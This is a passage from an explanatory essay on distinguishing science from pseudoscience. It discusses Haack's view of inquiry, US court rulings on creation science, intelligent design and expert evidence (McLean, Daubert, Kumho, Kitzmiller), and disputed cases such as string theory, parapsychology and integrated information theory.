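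But Mahner's line separates whole fields, many of which contain both good and bad claims. He puts traditional Chinese medicine on the illusory side, though Bárdos and Tuboly think its status is less clear. In the early 1970s the Chinese chemist Tu Youyou was looking for a malaria treatment when she read a fourth-century fever recipe that involved soaking sweet wormwood in water and wringing out the juice. Because the herb was soaked rather than boiled, she suspected that boiling destroyed the active ingredient. She extracted it at a lower temperature and obtained artemisinin, now a standard malaria drug. The recipe contained valuable knowledge, but it took modern tests to distinguish it from the many recipes that do not work.

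### Ordinary inquiry with better tools

The British-American philosopher Susan Haack argued in *Defending Science – Within Reason* (2003) that scientific inquiry is continuous with everyday empirical inquiry. Scientists, detectives and mechanics all make a guess, work out what should follow from it, look for evidence and decide what to think. According to Haack, no way of reasoning is used by all scientists and only by scientists, but scientists have better tools, such as instruments, mathematics, statistics and a community that shares and criticises evidence.

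Haack compared a body of evidence to a crossword puzzle. The clues are like observations, and the words already filled in are like background beliefs. In *What is Science and Why Should We Care?*, the physicist Alan Sokal uses her comparison to describe how the mature sciences support one another. If we change one word, we must also change words that cross it, usually only a few but sometimes a large part of the puzzle.

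In Haack's crossword analogy, a mechanic has a small puzzle, in which dim headlamps and a starter motor that only clicks both fit a flat battery. A meteorologist's explanation of a storm has to fit a much larger puzzle, which includes what physicists know about heat and gases. The analogy also explains what is wrong with homeopathy better than systematicity does. Homeopaths' remedies and symptoms may fit together neatly, but their belief in dilution conflicts with chemistry. Agreement among beliefs is not enough, because words in a crossword can cross correctly without answering the clues. Haack therefore requires observations as well.

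Mathematics is an awkward case for her account, because mathematicians do not test their theorems by observation but do rely, as scientists do, on a community that can find mistakes. In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Other mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found an error in the argument. The theorem is true, but nobody proved it until 1976.

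### A kind of knowledge or a degree of care?

People use the word "scientific" to describe both subject matter and care. They may call a claim about proteins scientific only because it belongs to biochemistry, but when they praise a detective for working scientifically, they mean that she is careful. Neither meaning is enough to define scientific knowledge. A definition based only on subject matter would include the careless work of Hansson's imaginary biochemists, and one based only on care would include a good mechanic's diagnosis of a single car. A definition has to include both, as well as something about how people treat mistakes.

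The *subject matter* must be a question that a research discipline studies. This condition excludes the mechanic's diagnosis but doesn't imply that the diagnosis is less reliable than a scientist's conclusion. The condition is partly a matter of convention, so failing it should never be a reason to disbelieve a claim.

The *support* must be as good as anyone can currently provide. Hansson's phrase "at the time being" allows well-supported claims to count as scientific knowledge even if later evidence overturns them. It does not require scientists to accept a poor guess because no better one is available. For example, nobody can reliably predict the day of the next great earthquake in California, so the most reliable statement about its timing is a probability over many years.

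*Openness to correction* means that other people can look for mistakes in a claim, and that those who hold it will change it if someone finds one. This is broader than falsifiability, since it covers mathematical proofs such as Kempe's as well as weather forecasts. It does not require experts to put all their knowledge into words. A mechanic may hear that a bearing is worn without being able to describe the sound, but anyone can open the engine and look. Good support and openness usually go together, but not always, as Gosset's secret work at the Guinness brewery shows.

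## How have courts drawn the line?

American judges have had to apply criteria for what counts as science in two kinds of case. In some, parents and others objected to what public schools taught as science. In others, one side wanted to keep the other side's expert from testifying to a jury. The judges' written opinions show why they wanted a criterion.

### Creation science in Arkansas

In March 1981 the governor of Arkansas signed Act 590, which required public schools to give "balanced treatment" to "creation-science" and "evolution-science". Church leaders, Jewish organisations, parents and a biology teacher were among those who sued. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to establish a religion, and courts at the time applied a three-part test from *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971). To be constitutional, a law had to have a secular purpose, have a main effect that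 neither advanced nor inhibited religion, and avoid entangling the government too closely with religion.

The Act defined creation science by six claims:

- The universe, energy and life began suddenly, from nothing.
- Mutation and natural selection could not have produced all living kinds from a single organism.
- Plants and animals change only within the fixed limits of the kinds originally created.
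- Humans and apes have separate ancestors.
- Catastrophes, including a worldwide flood, explain the Earth's geology.
- The Earth and living kinds began relatively recently.

Judge William Overton tried the case in December 1981. One of the witnesses against the Act was Michael Ruse, a British-born philosopher of biology who taught in Canada. Overton (1982), in *McLean v. Arkansas Bd. of Ed*, listed five essential characteristics of science, which he credited to "Ruse and other science witnesses":

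1. It follows natural law.
2. It explains things in terms of natural law.
3. People can test it against observations.
4. Its conclusions remain open to revision.
5. It is falsifiable.

Overton held that creation from nothing failed this test because it depends on a supernatural act, which follows no natural law and which nobody can test. He objected to some other claims as obscure. "Kinds" is not a scientific term, and one of the State's witnesses thought there might be from 100 to 10,000 of them. "Relatively recently" meant 6,000 to 20,000 years ago, a range creationists had worked out from Old Testament genealogies.

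He also considered how creationists worked. No recognised scientific journal had published an article supporting the Act's version of creation science. Some of the State's witnesses blamed closed-minded scientists, but none of them produced a paper that a journal had refused. Marianne Wilson, who ran the science curriculum in the state's largest school district, had tried to write a teaching guide to creation science. She could not find one genuinely scientific article in its favour, and resorted to material such as a *Reader's Digest* piece about atomic clocks. Even Paul Ellwanger, who drafted the model for the Act, had written in a letter that neither evolution nor creation qualified as a scientific theory. (Popper had once said much the same of Darwinism, but he had withdrawn it by then.)

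An unpopular theory could still meet the criteria on Overton's list. The State called the astronomer Chandra Wickramasinghe, who believed that comets had brought life to Earth. Few scientists agreed with him, but Overton accepted that his theory had the essential characteristics of science. Wickramasinghe's testimony also damaged the State's argument that any evidence against evolution was evidence for creation. That argument assumed there was no third possibility, but Wickramasinghe had proposed one.

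On 5 January 1982 Overton ruled that the Act failed all three parts of the *Lemon* test. He needed the finding that creation science is not science only for the second part, about the law's main effect. A law may advance religion as a side effect, so the Act might have survived that part if the lessons it required had also taught pupils some science. Since they did not, Overton concluded that the Act's only real effect was to advance religion. This step also depended on his separate finding that the six claims came from Genesis, because a subject can be unscientific without being religious. Bird Week and flag etiquette, which Arkansas law also required schools to teach, are examples.

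### Laudan and Ruse

Later in 1982, Laudan commented that the ruling's result was probably right but its reasoning was wrong. In his view, creationists make many testable claims about the age of the Earth, the flood and the limits to how far species can change. Scientists have tested these claims and found them false, so he thought creation science should be judged false.

The age of the Earth shows how strong this argument is. Half of any sample of uranium-238 turns into lead in about 4.5 billion years. If the Earth were 20,000 years old, only about three in a million of its uranium-238 atoms would have decayed in that time. Yet the oldest known crystals of zircon, a mineral that takes in uranium but almost no lead when it forms, contain nearly as many lead atoms from this decay as uranium atoms. A creationist can reply that uranium used to decay much faster, but he cannot say that no evidence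 could count against a young Earth.

At the trial, the State's side attacked radiometric dating. Robert Gentry had found tiny haloes in granite, which he attributed to radioactive polonium and which seemed inconsistent with constant rates of decay. Overton called the haloes "a minor mystery which will eventually be explained". Kuhn's normal scientists treat anomalies the same way, and this was a reasonable view of one odd result among thousands of consistent measurements. But Overton was weighing evidence, as Laudan recommended, and he would not have needed to if creation science were entirely untestable.

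Laudan also objected to the two conditions about natural law. Scientists often establish that something happens long before they can explain it by a law. Newton could not say what produces gravity, and when Laudan wrote, geologists accepted that continents move but did not know which physical laws accounted for the movement. Applied strictly, the conditions would have excluded both Newton's work on gravity and modern geology from science. Overton could have avoided this problem by requiring only that scientists look for natural explanations.

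Ruse replied that Laudan had overlooked what the judge had to decide. The Constitution bars public schools from teaching religion but not from teaching bad science. Showing only that creation science was false would not have stopped Arkansas from requiring it, so the plaintiffs set out to show that it was not science at all.

Laudan has the better argument about creation science, at least as the Act defined it. Creation from nothing may be untestable, but a doctrine that combines it with a young Earth and a worldwide flood is falsifiable, because evidence against any part counts against the whole. Ruse is right that the legal question was about religion, but the judge could have used Laudan's conclusion, that evidence has refuted creation science, in the second part of the test. Pupils learn no science from a lesson that presents a refuted doctrine as a serious alternative, so the only remaining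 effect is again religious. However, a judge would then have to rule on whether Noah's flood happened, and American courts try not to decide whether religious beliefs are true.

Overton gave a better reason elsewhere in his opinion. He wrote that people may approach an inquiry however they like, but cannot call their method scientific "if they start with a conclusion and refuse to change it". This is close to Popper's rule that scientists must accept refutations, and it applies even if creationism is testable. Laudan would object that Overton was judging the creationists instead of their claims. That is less of a fault in a court, because creationists had written the Act, and how they treated evidence helped to show whether they wanted to teach science or religion.

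Arkansas did not appeal, and the ruling was binding only within the court's own district. But according to *McLean v. Arkansas*, a page by NCSE, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, the US Supreme Court considered the ruling when deciding *Edwards v. Aguillard* (1987) and came to a similar decision. The Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana law much like Act 590 because its purpose was religious, and did not need a definition of science to do so.

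### Falsifiability and expert witnesses

In the second kind of case, judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert. From 1923 many American courts followed *Frye v. United States*, in which an appeals court had excluded lie-detector evidence because scientists did not generally accept the method. A judge could apply this test of general acceptance by finding out what specialists thought, much as an outsider can with Dawes's criterion.

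The Supreme Court replaced it in a case about Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy. Two children had been born with serious defects, and their families blamed the drug. More than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, had not found that it caused malformations. The families' experts relied instead on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the published data. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1993), the justices held that general acceptance was not a necessary condition for scientific evidence. The trial judge must decide whether the testimony is reliable as well as relevant, and may ask:

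- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has
- whether other specialists have reviewed it and a journal has published it
- how often the technique goes wrong, and whether there are standards for using it
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote the opinion, supported the first of these factors by quoting Popper's statement that a theory's scientific status depends on its falsifiability. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, wrote that he was "at a loss" to know what this meant and suspected that some federal judges would be too. He also worried that judges would have to become "amateur scientists". In a survey of 400 state judges published in 2001, Sophia Gatowski and colleagues found that only about one in twenty clearly understood falsifiability, although most called it useful. The term confuses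 even philosophers, because Popper used it both for a logical property of theories and as part of a set of rules for scientists.

More fundamentally, Susan Haack pointed out that the justices wanted a sign of reliability, but Popper denied that even severe tests provide one. The claim that Bendectin causes birth defects is falsifiable, because researchers can compare the babies of women who took the drug with other babies, but being falsifiable gives a jury no reason to believe it.

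A known error rate is more useful to a court than knowing only that a method is testable, because a judge needs the error rate to work out how often the method's results will be wrong. Suppose 10 in every 100 witnesses are lying, and a lie detector is wrong about 10 per cent of liars and 10 per cent of honest witnesses. It will correctly flag 9 of the liars, but it will also flag 9 of the 90 honest witnesses, so half the people it flags will be telling the truth.

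The justices sent the case back to the appeals court without applying the new test themselves. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for federal judges, reports that the appeals court excluded the families' experts again because they had done their research for the lawsuit, other specialists had not reviewed it, and they had not explained their methods. The court complained that it had only the experts' qualifications, conclusions and "assurances of reliability". None of these objections depends on falsifiability.

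### From "scientific" to "reliable"

The *Daubert* ruling applied to scientific evidence, so lawyers soon argued about which experts were scientists. In July 1993 a tyre burst on a minivan driven by Patrick Carmichael, and one of his passengers died. The Carmichaels sued the manufacturer, Kumho, and relied on Dennis Carlson, an engineer who had worked for Michelin for ten years. Carlson looked for four signs that the tyre had been overloaded or underinflated. If he found fewer than two, he blamed a defect in the tyre. He found slight traces of all four on the Carmichaels' tyre, as well as two badly repaired punctures, but judged the traces insignificant. He could not tell from the worn tread whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000.

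The trial judge excluded Carlson's evidence. An appeals court reversed that decision because it thought the *Daubert* test did not apply to Carlson, who relied on experience and not on science. In *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It held that judges must check the reliability of every kind of expert, and saw "no clear line" between scientific knowledge and technical or other specialised knowledge. Judges may use the *Daubert* factors where they help. For example, a judge might ask whether others in the trade would accept the training of a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart.

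Nobody had shown that Carlson's method worked. He could have tested it on tyres whose history other people knew, as Stander's trackers read the tracks of known animals. The justices found no articles that supported his test of two signs out of four, and no evidence that other tyre experts used it. They did not deny that experts can often recognise a misused tyre by sight and touch.

The decision largely follows Laudan's advice to ask how well a claim is supported instead of whether it is scientific. But the justices also had to judge whole fields. They remarked that general acceptance does not help when "the discipline itself lacks reliability", and gave astrology as an example. Astrologers may agree about what Mars means, but a judge has to know that astrology does not work. Courts therefore still need Mahner's distinction between reliable and illusory fields.

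Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains this approach. Under the text in force since 1 December 2023, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), a witness may qualify as an expert by "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education". The side that calls the expert must show the judge that the testimony "more likely than not" meets four conditions:

- (a) the jury, or a judge sitting without one, will understand the evidence or decide a fact better with the help of the expert's "scientific, technical, or other specialized knowledge"
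- (b) the expert had "sufficient facts or data" to work from
- (c) the expert's principles and methods are reliable
- (d) the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of them to the case

The words "more likely than not" were new in 2023. Some judges had been letting juries hear doubtful experts and decide how much weight to give them. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the rules committee's reporter, explains that the change was meant to reject that practice. Condition (d) used to require that the expert "has reliably applied" the methods, but now concerns the opinion itself, so that experts do not claim more than their methods can support. In *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26*, Mickus, Gray and colleagues (2026) count arguably ten federal appeals courts that apply the new text as the committee intended, though they wrote for an association of defence lawyers, who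 tend to benefit when courts exclude experts.

The word "scientific" appears only once in the rule, in a list with two alternatives. According to the official notes, an expert who is not a scientist should face the same scrutiny as one who is. The notes give the example of a police officer who has no scientific theory for interpreting drug dealers' code words but can tell the court how his experience led him to his interpretation. The notes also stress that reliable evidence need not be correct, so a judge may admit two experts who contradict each other.

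### Intelligent design in Dover

The Supreme Court's 1987 decision made it much harder to get creation science into public schools. Afterwards *Of Pandas and People*, a biology textbook then in preparation, replaced "creation" and related words with "intelligent design" about 150 times. Supporters of intelligent design hold that some features of living things are too complex to have evolved and that an intelligent agent must have designed them. They usually avoid saying who the agent was.

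In October 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, changed its biology curriculum. Pupils aged about fourteen were to hear a statement that called evolution a theory with gaps and "not a fact", and referred them to the book *Of Pandas and People* for another view. Eleven parents sued, and Judge John E. Jones III tried *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* for six weeks in the autumn of 2005. He concluded that pupils and adults in Dover would see the policy as an endorsement of religion. He then ruled on whether intelligent design is science, partly because he hoped to spare other courts a long trial on the same question.

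Jones said that the arguments for intelligent design might be true, but that it was not science. He gave three reasons, and considered each of them sufficient:

1. It allows supernatural causes, which science has excluded for centuries.
2. Its central argument treats evidence against evolution as evidence for design, as the State had done in Arkansas.
3. Scientists have refuted its criticisms of evolution.

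He added that its supporters had published no peer-reviewed research on it and that scientists had not accepted it.

The second and third reasons mostly concerned "irreducible complexity", an idea from the biochemist Michael Behe, who testified for the board. Behe calls a system irreducibly complex if it stops working when any one part is missing. His best-known example is the bacterial flagellum, a tail that some bacteria rotate to swim. He argued that natural selection could not build such a system step by step, because an incomplete version would do nothing useful.

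Kenneth Miller, a biologist who testified for the parents, answered that an incomplete flagellum might do something else. Some bacteria use a simpler structure, similar to part of the flagellum, to inject proteins into other cells. Behe had also cited the chain of reactions that makes blood clot, but blood still clots in whales and dolphins, which lack one part of the chain, and in puffer fish, which lack three. When lawyers showed Behe 58 papers, nine books and several textbook chapters on the evolution of the immune system, he said they were not good enough.

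Jones separated two claims about intelligent design, so he could hold both that it is untestable and that it has failed its tests without the kind of inconsistency Laudan found in the Arkansas ruling. The first claim, that evolution cannot produce the flagellum, is testable, and the evidence is against it. The second, that a designer produced the flagellum, would not follow even if Behe were right about evolution. Nobody can test this second claim until its supporters say something about what the designer can do or wants. An archaeologist can infer that someone made a flint axe because she knows what people use axes for and how they chip stone.

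### Can science test the supernatural?

For his first reason, Jones relied on methodological naturalism, the rule that scientists look only for natural explanations. The rule does not require them to believe that nothing supernatural exists, and many religious scientists follow it. The philosopher Robert Pennock, who testified for the parents, called it a ground rule of science. Miller defended it on practical grounds, arguing that if biologists attribute the flagellum to a being whose actions nobody can investigate, they have no reason to keep looking for another explanation. Behe admitted that his broader definition of science would also include astrology.

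Maarten Boudry, Stefaan Blancke and Johan Braeckman argued in 2010 that this was the wrong way to defend evolution. They distinguished two versions of methodological naturalism. In the first, science by its nature cannot deal with supernatural claims. In the second, scientists stopped looking for supernatural causes because such explanations had repeatedly failed while natural ones succeeded. Boudry and his colleagues defended the second version, under which scientists could change their minds if the evidence were good enough.

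People can test some supernatural claims. Nobody carried out the test of prayer that Tyndall had encouraged, but in 2006 Herbert Benson and colleagues published a trial of prayer with about 1,800 heart-surgery patients. Among patients who did not know whether strangers were praying for them, 52 per cent of those who received prayers had complications, compared with 51 per cent of those who did not. A believer may say that God does not answer prayers in experiments, but if far fewer of the patients who received prayers had had complications, believers and many scientists would have wanted to know why, and it would have been odd to say the result had nothing to do with science.

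A supernatural claim is therefore untestable when nobody says what the supernatural agent would do, as with the unnamed designer, and not merely because it is supernatural. Excluding supernatural causes by definition also lets creationists fairly complain that scientists would reject their theory however strong the evidence was. This complaint does not apply to Jones's second and third reasons.

Methodological naturalism was still convenient for Judge Jones, because it let him rule that intelligent design did not belong in a biology lesson without ruling on whether a designer exists. He needed to know only that biologists do not use supernatural explanations, which holds under both versions of the principle. Like the Arkansas ruling, his was binding only in his own district (Education Week, 2005). The board did not appeal, because voters had replaced most of the members who supported the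 policy.

### What courts needed from a criterion

Neither school case required a complete definition of science. The judges needed only one necessary condition of science that creation science or intelligent design failed to meet, along with evidence that the doctrine was religious. They did not have to decide whether economics or string theory is a science, and Overton's list would be a poor guide to those questions. The list worked in Arkansas because the Act's author denied that creation science was science, and because Overton had strong independent evidence about where the six claims came from.

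In both cases, the judges could probably have ruled on the evidence of religious purpose without any criterion of science, as the Supreme Court did in 1987. The criterion made their rulings more persuasive because it helped them answer the claim that schools were suppressing a rival theory. But by using it, they gave official support to a definition that does not fit the history of science.

These cases do not protect schools from pseudoscience in general. If a state required lessons in homeopathy, parents could show that it fails every test in Overton's opinion and still lose under the First Amendment, because homeopathy is not a religion. Future courts may also have less reason to ask whether a doctrine is science, because in *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022) the Supreme Court abandoned the *Lemon* test for establishment of religion and told judges to look to historical practice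 instead.

Courts that hear expert witnesses have had good reason to stop trying to define science. A jury deciding why a tyre burst needs to know whether the engineer's method gives the right answer, and it can't learn that from whether he is called a scientist. The *Daubert* factors help because they direct the judge to tests, error rates and the opinions of other specialists. But the factors have no fixed weights, so two judges can reasonably disagree about the same expert, and appeals courts will usually let either decision stand.

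## Where do the criteria agree, and where do they part?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pseudoscience, philosophers agree almost unanimously that creationism, astrology, homeopathy, dowsing and Holocaust denial are pseudosciences, but disagree almost completely about the criteria behind these judgements. Bárdos and Tuboly note that Hansson called this "the puzzle" of demarcation in 2009. Similarly, judges may disagree about whether to let a tyre expert testify, but hardly any would let an astrologer testify about the influence of Mars.

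The criteria may agree about the famous cases partly because those cases fail almost every test. Doctors who disagree about where high blood pressure begins will still agree about a patient whose reading is far above every proposed limit. Philosophers also choose their criteria partly to get the famous cases right, as Laudan said they must. They reject criteria that count astrology as science, so the surviving criteria all exclude it, and that agreement doesn't help us choose among them.

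The agreement may be narrower than Hansson thought. To check it, Letrud (2022), in *Do we Know it When we See it?*, searched an index of philosophy publications for works by professional philosophers that used the word "pseudoscience" or "pseudoscientific". He ended up with 149 articles, books and chapters, nearly all published after 1987, and recorded how each classified its examples. Of the 511 examples, 319 were called pseudoscience in at least one work, but 193 of those were called pseudoscience in only one.

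Letrud found nine examples that at least a tenth of the works call pseudoscience, an admittedly arbitrary threshold. Astrology came first, with 47 works applying the label and 2 rejecting it. The others were creationism, homeopathy (34 to 1), intelligent design, parapsychology (24 to 6), UFOs, creation science, alternative medicine and the theory that aliens visited ancient civilisations. Letrud concluded that philosophers probably share a few standard examples, but that the evidence for a wider consensus is inconclusive.

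Pigliucci replied in 2024 that philosophers don't mention most of the examples. The Bermuda Triangle comes up only four times in the whole sample. A 1980 paper on sociobiology names only astrology and biorhythms as pseudosciences, but we can't infer its author's opinion of homeopathy from that. This is a fair point, and Letrud had already remarked that few authors dissented. Of the 126 examples that at least two works called pseudoscience, 124 had a majority in favour of the label. But that figure probably exaggerates the agreement, because authors tend to pick examples they expect their readers to accept. Pigliucci suggests looking in sceptics' magazines instead, but that would mainly show agreement among sceptics.

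Hansson's puzzle therefore holds for a few famous doctrines. We can learn more from disputed cases about how the criteria differ.

### String theory

Physicists describe gravity with general relativity and the other known forces with quantum theory, but they have not combined the two into one tested theory. String theory is the most popular attempt. In string theory, particles are tiny vibrating strings, and space has extra dimensions curled up too small to notice. Wolchover (2026), in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, gives the scale as about 10⁻³³ centimetres and says this structure is probably too small for anyone ever to detect.

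Physicists study smaller distances by colliding particles at higher energies. To examine distances of 10⁻³³ centimetres directly, they would need about 10¹⁶ tera-electronvolts (TeV). The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva reaches 13.6 TeV, which is too weak by a factor of nearly a million billion. In *Experimental Particle Physics Priorities 2025*, DeMont, Faraggi and colleagues (2025) ask what experiments would be most useful to string theorists and recommend a collider of 50 to 60 TeV. Physicists would use it to study the Higgs boson, which is connected with how other particles get their mass. They might also find new particles that some versions of string theory contain, but the collider would not reveal the strings unless they are far larger than most physicists expect.

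The theory is also very flexible. Theorists often estimate that its extra dimensions can curl up in about 10⁵⁰⁰ ways, each giving different particles and forces. If an experiment rules out one version, a theorist can move to another.

In *Defend the integrity of physics*, Ellis and Silk (2014) objected to colleagues who argued that a sufficiently elegant and explanatory theory need not face experiments. They agreed with the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder that "post-empirical science is an oxymoron". They held that a theory is not scientific if no possible evidence would persuade its supporters to abandon it. They acknowledged that experiments can in principle test some aspects of string theory, such as supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry central to the theory, in which every kind of particle has a partner that nobody has yet seen. The Large Hadron Collider has found no such partners, but supporters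 can always say that they are too heavy for it to produce.

Ellis and Silk appealed to Popper, but his logical condition is easier to meet than they suggest. It requires only a possible observation that would contradict the theory, even if nobody can make that observation in practice. Šekrst (2026), in *Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology*, makes a similar distinction about life in the ocean beneath the ice of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. We cannot yet refute the claim that Europa has life, because even if a probe found nothing, there might be life elsewhere in the ocean. Some possible evidence would count against the claim, but we cannot reach it. Likewise, a definite version of string theory that specifies what happens at 10¹⁶ TeV could be contradicted by observations that we cannot make in practice. Ellis and Silk's objection is stronger against string theory as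 a whole, because theorists have not finished formulating it and can choose among so many versions.

#### Trust without direct tests

Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, argues that physicists can have good reasons to trust string theory before they can test it. He gives three arguments:

1. Physicists have searched hard for another theory that solves the same problem and have not found one.
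2. String theory has turned out to explain things that its inventors did not design it to explain.
3. Earlier theories in particle physics that had the same kind of support usually passed their tests later.

All three are meant to show that few possible theories could do what string theory does. If only a few could, the right one is less likely to be a theory nobody has thought of.

The argument from missing alternatives depends on how good physicists are at finding them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we start with a 20 per cent chance that string theory has no workable rival. If physicists would overlook an existing rival only 20 per cent of the time, their failure to find one raises that chance to 56 per cent. If they would overlook it 90 per cent of the time, the chance rises only to 22 per cent. Dawid uses the third argument to deal with this problem, since physicists who often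 missed better theories would not have had so many successes. His best example is the Higgs mechanism, which almost all particle physicists trusted before anyone detected the Higgs boson in 2012.

Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, replies that alternatives do exist. One is loop quantum gravity, which he works on himself. Its supporters also call it the only option, because they start from different assumptions. Ellis and Silk add that there may be no need for a single theory of all the forces. Against the third argument, *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) argues that general relativity and the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, are awkward precedents. General relativity gave the right figure for Mercury's orbit from the beginning. The Higgs mechanism belonged to a theory that had already correctly predicted the masses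 of two other particles, the W and Z bosons. Neither had to rely on indirect arguments alone, as string theory does.

The argument from unexpected explanations is the most persuasive of the three. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), though critical of Dawid's approach, accepts that physicists generally regard such explanations as a sign of promise. In 1996, for example, Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to count the possible internal states of certain idealised black holes. The entropy they calculated (a measure of the number of such states) matched the result of a formula that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had found in the 1970s without using strings. But nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole, so the two theoretical results agree with each other but haven't been checked against observation.

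Dawid claims less than his critics sometimes suggest. He thinks none of the arguments is enough alone, and that even together they can never be conclusive. He calls them "confirmation" only in the technical sense that they raise a theory's probability. Rovelli objects that this language blurs the difference between theories we trust with our lives, such as Newtonian mechanics, and theories we would not. In a later article, *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid reports that string theorists now tend to defend their theory in public as worth pursuing, not as probably correct. He still thinks the case that it is correct is as strong as it was 25 years ago.

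#### Has string theory made predictions?

*Particle physics* (2025) criticises string theory for never having made an unambiguous prediction, whereas Rovelli lists several predictions that failed. String theorists had predicted that the Large Hadron Collider would find supersymmetric particles and small black holes, and that gravity would depart from Newton's law at distances below a millimetre. Both criticisms can be fair, because theorists derived these predictions from particular versions of the theory combined with extra assumptions.

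Rovelli accepts that such failures do not falsify string theory, but says they make it much less probable. The size of the drop depends on what the theory had led people to expect. Suppose we think string theory is 50 per cent likely to be true, and that the chance of finding supersymmetric particles would be 10 per cent if it were false. If string theory would give an 80 per cent chance of finding them, then finding none lowers its probability to 18 per cent. If it would give only a 20 per cent chance, its probability falls only to 47 per cent. A physicist who had been confident of finding the particles should therefore be much less confident of the theory now. Yet Rovelli reports that Joseph Polchinski, a leading string theorist, put its probability at 98.5 per cent.

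String theory does badly on Kuhn's and Lakatos's criteria. String theorists solve hard mathematical puzzles, but Kuhn also required predictions about nature that succeed consistently. Lakatos required at least some confirmed novel predictions. He set no deadline, but string theory has had none in the 58 years since it first appeared. Pigliucci scored it high on theory and low on evidence. String theorists do much better on criteria about how a research community behaves. They publish in ordinary physics journals, where physicists who think the project is a mistake can criticise them.

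The theory can reasonably be called unconfirmed science. By Hansson's definition, physicists who say it is promising but untested are not promoting pseudoscience, though those who tell the public it is almost certainly true come much closer to doing so.

### Parapsychology

Parapsychologists have the opposite problem, because they can test their claims cheaply and have done so for more than a century. One of the powers they look for is precognition, the ability to sense future events.

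In 2011 Daryl Bem, a respected social psychologist at Cornell University, published nine experiments on precognition in a leading psychology journal. More than 1,000 people took part. In the first experiment, 100 students saw two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture's position only after each guess, so nobody could have known it by ordinary means. The students were right 53.1 per cent of the time when the picture was erotic and 49.8 per cent when it was not, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Chance alone would produce a score as high as 53.1 per cent only about once in a hundred such experiments. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results.

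In 2012 Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French reported three attempts, with 150 participants in all, to reproduce an experiment by Bem in which students seemed to remember words better if they practised them *after* the memory test. They found no such effect. Jeff Galak and colleagues ran seven experiments of this kind with 3,289 participants, and the average effect was close to zero. Bem and three colleagues replied in 2015 with an analysis that combined 90 experiments and found a small effect overall. Such an analysis can mislead if researchers were more likely to publish their successes, or chose how to analyse the data after seeing them.

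The Transparent Psi Project, whose results Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues published in 2023, avoided these problems. A panel that included supporters and critics of Bem's hypothesis agreed on the design, and the researchers preregistered it. Ten laboratories then repeated Bem's first experiment with 2,115 participants. The software sent the data to a public archive in real time, and outside auditors checked the procedure.

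In 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures, participants were right 49.89 per cent of the time. With that many guesses, chance alone would usually give a result within about half a percentage point of 50 per cent. If the true rate had been Bem's 53 per cent, the project would almost certainly have detected it, so the claim failed a severe test in Mayo's sense. A much smaller effect remains possible, as it does after any experiment of this kind, but a supporter would now need some other reason to believe in one.

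#### Following the rules and finding nothing

This project followed the rules of method more strictly than most research in psychology. If following those rules were enough to make a field a source of scientific knowledge about its subject, parapsychology would now qualify. But all we learned about precognition from the project is that this effect did not appear, which is scientific knowledge that any psychologist could have contributed. The rules make researchers likely to notice when they are wrong, but can't ensure that there is anything to find.

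We should therefore distinguish parapsychological research from the doctrine that people have psychic powers. The project was good science, and a parapsychologist who accepts its result is behaving as a scientist should, but one who keeps citing Bem's 53 per cent as established without mentioning the later studies is promoting pseudoscience. This may be why philosophers disagree more about parapsychology than about astrology. Six works in Letrud's sample classify parapsychology as something other than pseudoscience.

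The episode also embarrassed psychology. Bem's methods were not unusual for his field in 2011, and if they could make precognition look real, they could do the same for many other effects that do not exist. The affair helped persuade psychologists to tighten their standards. Parapsychologists had been ahead of them in one respect, since the *European Journal of Parapsychology* began reviewing some studies before data collection in the 1970s, decades before registered reports became common elsewhere. If there are no psychic powers, the share of parapsychology experiments that seem to find them shows how often the accepted methods produce false positives.

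Bem's claim meets Popper's logical condition, because the Transparent Psi Project tested it, but parapsychologists who make untested excuses for failed tests break Popper's rules. On Kuhn's criterion, parapsychology has the same weakness as astrology. Parapsychologists have no accepted theory of how precognition works, so they cannot tell from a hit rate of 49.89 per cent what to change next. Their methods have improved a great deal since the nineteenth century, but they have not found a reliable effect, so Lakatos would see little progress. Bunge's complaint about poor controls does not apply to the project, but his complaint that the field lacks laws still holds.

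The criteria based on the scientific community give no clear answer about parapsychology. The Parapsychological Association has been an affiliate of the American Association for the Advancement of Science since 1969, and the physicist John Wheeler tried unsuccessfully to have it expelled in 1979. But most scientists who have considered its members' claims reject them. Under Dawes's criterion, an outsider should give more weight to that rejection than to the affiliation, because an organization can be an affiliate without having shown that its claims are true.

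### Integrated information theory

In 2004 the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed the integrated information theory of consciousness. He starts from features he thinks every experience has, such as unity, and works out what a physical system would need to have experiences. He concludes that its parts must affect one another in a way that we cannot reduce to the effects of separate pieces. The theory measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi), which is roughly what would be lost if we divided the system with the cut that makes the least difference.

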